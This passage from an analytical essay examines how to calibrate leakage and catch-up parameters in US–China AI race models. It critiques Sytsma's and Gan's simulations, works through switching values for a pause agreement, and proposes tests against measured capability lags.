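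Borrowed figures also come mostly from successful innovations. Mansfield's products had all reached the market, and the Australian inventions had all seemed worth a patent application. Firms are more likely to copy successes, so these samples probably overstate how fast knowledge in general leaks. That matters less for a race model, which follows successes at the frontier. The size of the innovations is more relevant. Levin and colleagues found that major innovations were slower and more expensive to duplicate than typical ones, so a rate based on typical products will be too high if progress in the race comes in large jumps.

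Any historical leakage rate is unstable because leaders can change how much they keep secret. Hall points out that depreciation depends on the behaviour of a firm and its competitors, so there is no reason to expect it to stay constant. Suppose a follower's own research runs at 75 percent of the leader's speed and leakage is 0.75 a year, which gives a steady lag of four months. If the leader becomes alarmed and halves the leakage, the lag gradually grows to eight months, but a modeller using a rate from before the change would still predict four.

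Executives in the survey also considered secrecy more effective for production processes than for products, which firms want to advertise and customers can examine. A lab's training methods resemble a process, while its AI model's answers are closer to a product. Tighter secrecy might therefore slow the leakage of methods but do little about distillation, and a single rate taken from another industry can't represent both.

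### Is a borrowed figure better than a guess?

A modeller might reply that the 15 percent figure at least comes from published research, and that the alternative is to make a number up. Borrowing an estimate does let readers check the source, and it gives the modeller less freedom to choose a value that produces the conclusion they prefer. Sytsma also uses a wide range instead of a single number and warns that the upper end has no historical precedent.

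But the modeller still has to guess which industry and method to borrow from. Published research gives a rate of 0.01 to 0.05 a year based on Australian inventors' revenue, and 1.32 for the American car industry, which happens to be close to Gan's figure. A citation can also make a number look like a measurement of leakage when it isn't, so readers may question it less than they would an open guess.

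The better use of a borrowed figure is as a wide prior, a range of values that seem plausible before looking at evidence from AI. One way to build it from the 15 percent convention is as follows:

1. Convert 15 percent a year into a continuous rate of 0.16.
2. Multiply it by 1 to 8 for pace. The low end assumes that leakage is no faster in AI than elsewhere, and the high end assumes full rescaling to a three-month cycle.
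3. Multiply it by 0.25 to 1 for the part of depreciation that is imitation. This is a guess, because nobody knows the split.

This gives a leakage rate between 0.04 and 1.3 a year. If speeds are constant and the lag is 6.5 months, that corresponds to a diffusion share between 2 and 70 percent.

The values should be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that the prior gives 0.04 to 0.23 the same weight as 0.23 to 1.3. An even spread on an ordinary scale would put about 85 percent of the weight above 0.23, although there is no evidence that high values are more likely. Even on the logarithmic scale, about two fifths of the prior lies above 0.30, beyond Sytsma's fastest convergence.

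In a model like Sytsma's, this prior should replace only the leakage part of λ. The leader's self-reinforcement needs its own parameter. The limit of 0.50 can't be used for that parameter without adjustment, because the assumption that only a quarter of the speed-up persists already subtracts leakage. Evidence from AI should narrow the prior. For example, Epoch AI's low-confidence guess about distillation implies a rate of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 a year, or 0.4 to 0.6 after halving it because the savings don't apply to experiments. Both ranges fall in the upper half of the prior and are faster than any rate in Sytsma's simulations.

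## Setting ranges and testing the calibrated model

Nobody can measure the catch-up rate δ directly, but a modeller can calculate a range for it from the lag and the speed of the follower's own research. For the race between the United States and China, Gan uses a lag of 4 to 8 months, the AI Futures Project's range for the American lead. Epoch AI's scores for open and closed models are consistent with that range. The 90 percent confidence interval for the gap between the two in early 2026 runs from 7 to 11 points, which equals 4.2 to 6.6 months if the frontier gains 20 points a year and 6.0 to 9.4 months if it gains 14.

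The speed of the follower's own research is harder to estimate. If it is 0.3 to 0.8 of the leader's speed (a/v), leakage supplies 20 to 70 percent of the follower's progress. This range covers the 42 to 67 percent derived above from Epoch AI's guess about distillation but excludes Gan's 81 percent, which looks high given how many chips Chinese labs have.

If speeds are constant and the gap is steady, δ is (1 − a/v)/L and the catch-up time is ln(v/a)/δ. The table shows the corners and middle of the range.

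| Lag (months) | Own research (a/v) | δ per month | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.175 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.050 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.088 | 13.8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 8.9 |

The highest δ is seven times the lowest, but the longest catch-up time is only about three times the shortest. A follower that gets little from leakage must be doing strong research of its own, or it would be further behind. That research also helps it catch up when the leader stops, which partly offsets the effect of low leakage.

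For a question about pauses, a modeller can tolerate a very uncertain δ and should focus on estimating the lag. Doubling the lag doubles the catch-up time, while going from an a/v of 0.8 to 0.3 at the same lag raises it by only 54 percent. For a question about security, the modeller should prioritise estimating δ over the lag. If leakage stopped completely, the lag would grow by 2.4 months in a year at an a/v of 0.8 and by 8.4 months at 0.3, regardless of the initial lag.

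### Drawing parameters jointly

Modellers often explore a range with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the model many times with parameter values drawn at random. If δ is drawn from 0.025 to 0.175 and a/v is drawn independently from 0.3 to 0.8, most of the combinations contradict the lag that the modeller started from. A δ of 0.025 with an a/v of 0.3 implies a lag of 28 months, and a δ of 0.175 with an a/v of 0.8 implies one of 1.1 months. If all values are equally likely, only three draws in eight give a lag between 4 and 8 months.

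The bad draws change the conclusions. They widen the range of catch-up times from 4.5–13.8 months to 1.3–48 months. If the leader pauses for a year, it is still ahead at the end in 19 percent of the independent draws, compared with only 3 percent when the modeller draws the lag and a/v and calculates δ from them.

Fixing the starting lag at six months doesn't solve the problem. A follower with a δ of 0.025 and an a/v of 0.3 would then move at 45 percent of the leader's speed, so the lag would grow by more than half a month every month. The lags Epoch AI measured grew far more slowly.

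The modeller can avoid these problems by drawing the lag and a/v and calculating δ from them. If the model is too complicated for a formula, they can draw every parameter, simulate the lag, and discard runs where it falls outside the observed range. Drawing the lag and a/v independently still assumes that they are unrelated. If followers with weak research also tend to have long lags, independent draws understate the probability of the longest catch-up times.

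### Halving leakage in Gan's model

Gan derives that cutting the follower's own research by 1 percent adds about 1 percent of the lag to the catch-up time, while cutting δ by 1 percent adds about 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a lag of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months, a 10 percent cut in either the follower's research or δ adds about 0.6 months.

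That equality is a coincidence of the numbers Gan chose. A small percentage cut in leakage delays the follower more than the same cut in its own research only if the catch-up time is more than twice the lag, which requires a diffusion share above 80 percent. The share is at most 70 percent throughout the range worked out above, so the cut in research causes the longer delay. This comparison doesn't account for how hard each cut is to achieve.

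For larger changes, Gan runs the full model. The leader pauses its capability research at the start but continues safety research, while the follower keeps racing. The last two columns give the probability of a global catastrophe in this scenario.

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time (months) | Catastrophe, 12-month pause | Catastrophe, longest pause that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 29% | 29% |
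| Growth of research capacity halved | 13.3 | 28% | 24% |
| Own research speed cut by 25% | 13.5 | 28% | 24% |
| Leakage halved | 14.9 | 25% | 18% |

Halving leakage adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 11.2 percentage points. Of that reduction, 6.9 points depend on the leader using the extra time to pause for longer. A government that halved leakage but kept to a 12-month pause would lower the probability by only 4.4 points.

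The probabilities also depend on the assumption that the danger ends for both countries as soon as one of them reaches the final milestone. If the follower's development continues and stays dangerous, the chance of catastrophe under the leader's longest pause is 94 percent instead of 29 percent. This assumption therefore matters far more than the leakage parameter, and Gan says that it is not a result of the model. Gan also does not model the cost or feasibility of the interventions.

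In Gan's model, the effect of halving the leakage parameter δ depends on whether the follower's own research is held fixed. In the policy table, the follower's research stays the same, and the catch-up time rises from 12 months to 14.9. Elsewhere, Gan raises the follower's research enough to keep it six months behind the leader, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 7.6.

Both calculations are correct. The policy table shows what happens if somebody reduces leakage, while the other calculation shows what follows if leakage was always half of what the modeller thought. A sensitivity analysis that lowers only δ estimates the effect of a policy, so it cannot also show the uncertainty in the calibration. When the lag is held at six months, a lower δ moves the result in the opposite direction.

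### What Sytsma's percentages count

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, 500 for each combination of four head starts (3, 6, 12 or 24 months) and two speeds of investment. Each run draws every remaining parameter independently and uniformly from its range, then follows the two economies for 20 years. A run converges if the leader's advantage would eventually fade, and diverges if it would keep growing.

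Depending on the combination of settings, 20.0 to 23.6 percent of runs converge, so on average 79 percent diverge. In 51 percent of runs, the leader becomes at least a hundred times as rich as the follower within the 20 years. With fast investment, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raises the share of runs with such a gap from 46 to 62 percent, but it hardly affects how many runs diverge.

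Divergence can also be mild. In the 28 percent of runs that diverge without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

The convergence term λ explains most of these results. Within Sytsma's ranges, any run with a positive λ diverges, whatever the other parameters are, and about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs have a positive λ. Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942 have a positive λ. Another 80 reach it mainly because the leader invests its extra income in more hardware. The last 2 reach it mainly because wider use of AI makes the AI better, which encourages even wider use.

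The range chosen for λ therefore largely determines the headline percentages. The next table reweights Sytsma's runs to show what those percentages would be if positive values of λ were less common. This assumes that outcomes among the positive draws and among the negative draws stay the same.

| Draws with a positive λ | Runs that diverge | Runs with a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 79% | 51% |
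| 50% | 72% | 42% |
| 25% | 58% | 24% |
| None | 44% | 5% |

The evidence doesn't favour one row over another. Sytsma warns against reading the results as forecasts, but readers may well take a statement such as "79 percent of simulations diverge" for a probability. The percentage is the share of the chosen parameter space that produces divergence. If a modeller, out of caution, extends the parameter ranges further into the region that produces divergence, the percentage rises without any new evidence.

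Sytsma's robustness checks rule out some worries, but they don't remove this problem because they don't vary the range of λ. Changing key parameters by 20 percent in a set of example scenarios almost never changed the type of outcome, and lowering capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 moved the share of divergent runs by less than a percentage point.

Policy conclusions also depend on λ. Sytsma tests a package of measures that restrict the leader's technology and hardware once the leader is five times as rich as the follower. At medium strength, the package prevents a hundredfold gap in 6 percent of the cases with a positive λ and in 68 percent of the rest.

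Sytsma draws the two convergence rates independently, which probably distorts the results too. Tighter security at leading labs would slow the spread of both the technology and the know-how for deploying it, so the two rates should tend to move together. Independent draws pair fast convergence in one with slow convergence in the other as often as any other combination.

### Switching values

A switching value is the value of a parameter at which a model's conclusion reverses. Gan's model of an agreement contains a good example. Two countries agree to pause, and each can secretly break the agreement. In Gan's illustrative units, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that nobody answers 3.2. The calculation has three steps:

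1. A country caught cheating ends up in the open race, worth 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent.
2. Inspectors make discoveries at random, at a rate of m a month. To reach 32 percent, m times the catch-up time must be at least 0.383.
3. Cooperation gains each country 1.5 over racing, and monitoring costs each of them 27m. Neither will accept an m above 0.056.

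Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 (before rounding) gives a threshold of 6.89 months. If the follower could catch up faster than that, enough monitoring to deter it would cost more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's baseline, the catch-up time starts at 12 months, falls as the follower's computing power grows, and drops below this threshold 18.9 months into the pause.

A modeller can convert this threshold into a leakage threshold. The table, calculated with the constant-speed formula, shows how much of the follower's progress must come from leakage for the agreement to be possible at the start of the pause.

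| Lag (months) | Minimum diffusion share |
|---|---|
| 4 | 70% |
| 5 | 49% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 7 or more | None |

If the lag is six months, the agreement can start whether the leakage share is 40 or 80 percent, so a reader who believes in that lag doesn't need to choose between the two. A reader who believes in a four-month lag has to decide whether leakage is above 70 percent, which few of the estimates support. Using only a best guess of, say, 50 percent and a five-month lag would have produced a "yes" without showing how close the call was.

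When the evidence is weak, a switching value (the parameter value at which the model's conclusion changes) is often more useful than a best guess. Deciding whether a parameter lies above or below that value is easier than estimating it. People who disagree about the parameter can still agree about the conclusion if their estimates all fall on the same side. If the estimates fall on both sides, they know that measuring the parameter more precisely would settle the disagreement.

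Switching values depend on the other inputs, however, and Gan's depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Halving that cost lowers the threshold to 3.45 months, so every combination in the worked range passes, since the shortest catch-up time is 4.5 months. Doubling it raises the threshold to 13.79 months, just above the longest catch-up time of 13.76 months, so no combination passes. Leakage affects the answer only when the monitoring cost is between half and twice its original value. Gan's payoff values are not based on evidence, so a reviewer should question them and the monitoring cost before asking for a better δ.

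Sytsma's model has a switching value for λ, which the percentages hide. When hardware limits how widely the leader can use AI, the stability conditions in Sytsma's appendix give

λ = −βμ / (−λₕ − μ)

Here β is how much the leader learns from using AI, μ is how strongly extra income speeds up investment in hardware, and λₕ is the convergence rate for hardware. With all three at the middle of their ranges (0.5, 0.0515 and −0.235), the switching value of λ is −0.14. The lead fades if λ is below that value and grows if it is above.

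Sytsma's borrowed central value for convergence, −0.15, is almost exactly the value at which the conclusion reverses. Learning from use (β) matters as much, since raising β from 0 to 1 moves this switching value from 0 to −0.28. Sytsma says β has no empirical precedent.

Separating λ into self-reinforcement and leakage makes the condition easier to judge. The lead fades if leakage exceeds self-reinforcement by more than 0.14 a year. If technology leaked between the two economies at the rate in Gan's calibration, 1.28 a year, self-reinforcement would have to exceed 1.14 for the lead to last. At a leakage rate of 0.5, it would have to exceed only 0.36.

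### Predicting later lags from earlier ones

A calibrated model should also predict something that the modeller didn't use to calibrate it. The easiest test is to fit the model to early lags and predict later ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months up to October 2025. A model with constant speeds, fitted to that average, also predicts three months for early 2026, when the measured lag was four. But every δ, with its matching a/v, gives this same prediction, so the test can't show which δ is right.

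Later lags become informative when conditions change. Suppose the leader's speed doubled when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while the follower's own research and δ stayed the same. After 18 months, about the middle of Epoch AI's 2026 period, the lag would have grown from 3 months to 6.7 if a/v had been 0.8 before the change, but only to 3.6 if it had been 0.3.

The measured four months seem to favour heavy leakage. However, the follower may also have sped up its own research by learning to train reasoning models, in which case any mix of research and leakage could have kept the lag near three months. The measured lag also depends on how ties are treated. Under Epoch AI's stricter rule, the lag in 2026 was six months, which is closer to 6.7. A fair test would use the same tie rule and averaging method for both periods.

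Unusual gaps offer another test, because δ determines how quickly they return to normal. Six months after a sudden jump by the leader, 35 percent of the extra gap should remain if δ is 0.175, and 86 percent if it is 0.025. Followers also improve in jumps, so a single release is too noisy to test this, but an average over many releases could narrow the range for δ.

In any of these tests, the model should do better than predicting that the lag will stay the same. If it doesn't, the leakage parameter has added nothing to the forecast.

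### Shocks that change one parameter

The most useful events for testing change only one parameter. The table compares two followers that start six months behind the leader, an independent one with an a/v of 0.8 and a δ of 0.033, and a copying one with an a/v of 0.3 and a δ of 0.117. The table shows the gap one year after each event, in months of progress at the leader's original speed, assuming that research grows with the square root of compute.

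| Event | Parameter that changes | Independent follower | Copying follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower loses half its compute | a | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| Leader closes off half the leakage | δ | 7.1 | 9.0 |
| Leader halves its speed | v | 1.1 | 2.8 |

The predictions differ by less than two months in each row. That is no larger than the uncertainty in some published lags, so observing a single event for a year would rarely show whether a follower copies or works independently. A second year of observation helps, because the difference after a loss of compute grows from 1.7 months to 3.2. Observing both kinds of event helps more, because losing compute sets the independent follower back more than the copying follower, while losing access does the reverse.

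**Compute.** The follower in a race model is a project, and a country's total compute may be a poor guide to how much its best project has. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will trail by only three to six months despite a fivefold American advantage in compute, because both countries divide their chips among many companies. It estimates that OpenAI has 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In its scenario, China puts two thirds of its compute into one national project, which would multiply the follower's own research speed without increasing the country's total compute. A researcher should therefore measure the compute of the leading Chinese lab before and after the event.

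Export controls are an obvious candidate for this test, and Anthropic credits them, along with innovation, for the American lead in compute. But they may also change δ, because how much a lab distils depends partly on its chips.

When a leader stops rivals from using its models, δ should fall, but outside testers may lose access too. If a lab withholds a model to prevent distillation, the measured lag can shrink just as the real lag starts to grow. The researcher needs test results for the leader's best model, public or not, from before and after the leader restricts access.

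A slowdown by the leader would provide the strongest test, since it comes closest to the pause that many race models try to predict, but it hasn't happened yet. The two followers would diverge further over time, and only the independent one would overtake the leader, after about 15 months. According to the AI Futures Project, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies have signed an open letter asking the American government to support work on ways to pace AI development. Modellers should publish their predictions before any slowdown starts.

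### What failure looks like

A test is worth running only if the modeller says beforehand which results would count against the model. Suppose the starting lag is six months, the range for a/v is 0.3 to 0.8, and the leader takes steps meant to stop half the leakage. The model then predicts a lag of 7.1 to 9.0 months after a year. If the measured lag is still six months, allowing for noise, either the follower was getting less from leakage than the range allows, or the leader's steps stopped less than half the leakage.

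Without separate evidence on the measures, such as how many queries the follower's accounts still send, the modeller can always blame the measures rather than reject the model. Changes in leakage could not fully explain a lag of 16 months, because even ending leakage completely would bring the lag to at most 14.4 months in a year. Something else would have to have slowed the follower or sped up the leader.

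Some failures show up in the fitting. If the best δ is 0.05 for one year and 0.15 for the next, but access did not change, the parameter is probably absorbing changes in compute or in how researchers measured the lag. It is also a failure if the range is so wide that the model allows any lag from 1 to 28 months, because no result could contradict it.

If the model fails a test, the modeller should change the range. A modeller who instead adds a parameter to repair the fit should test the model again on data not used in the repair.

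### What a published calibration should state

Readers can check a calibration if it states five things. For the example in this section, they would be:

- **Parameter form:** a catch-up rate δ, the fraction of the capability gap that leakage closes per month, flowing only from leader to follower.
- **Source:** a lag of 4 to 8 months, which is a published judgement broadly consistent with benchmark scores, and an a/v of 0.3 to 0.8, which is the modeller's own judgement based on evidence about distillation and compute.
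- **Conversion:** δ = (1 − a/v)/L, assuming constant speeds and a steady gap.
- **Joint range:** δ from 0.025 to 0.175 a month, always calculated from the lag and a/v and never drawn separately. Catch-up times run from 4.5 to 13.8 months.
- **Switching value:** a catch-up time of 6.89 months, below which Gan's agreement cannot start. With a six-month lag, this corresponds to a diffusion share of 25 percent, or a δ of 0.041 a month.
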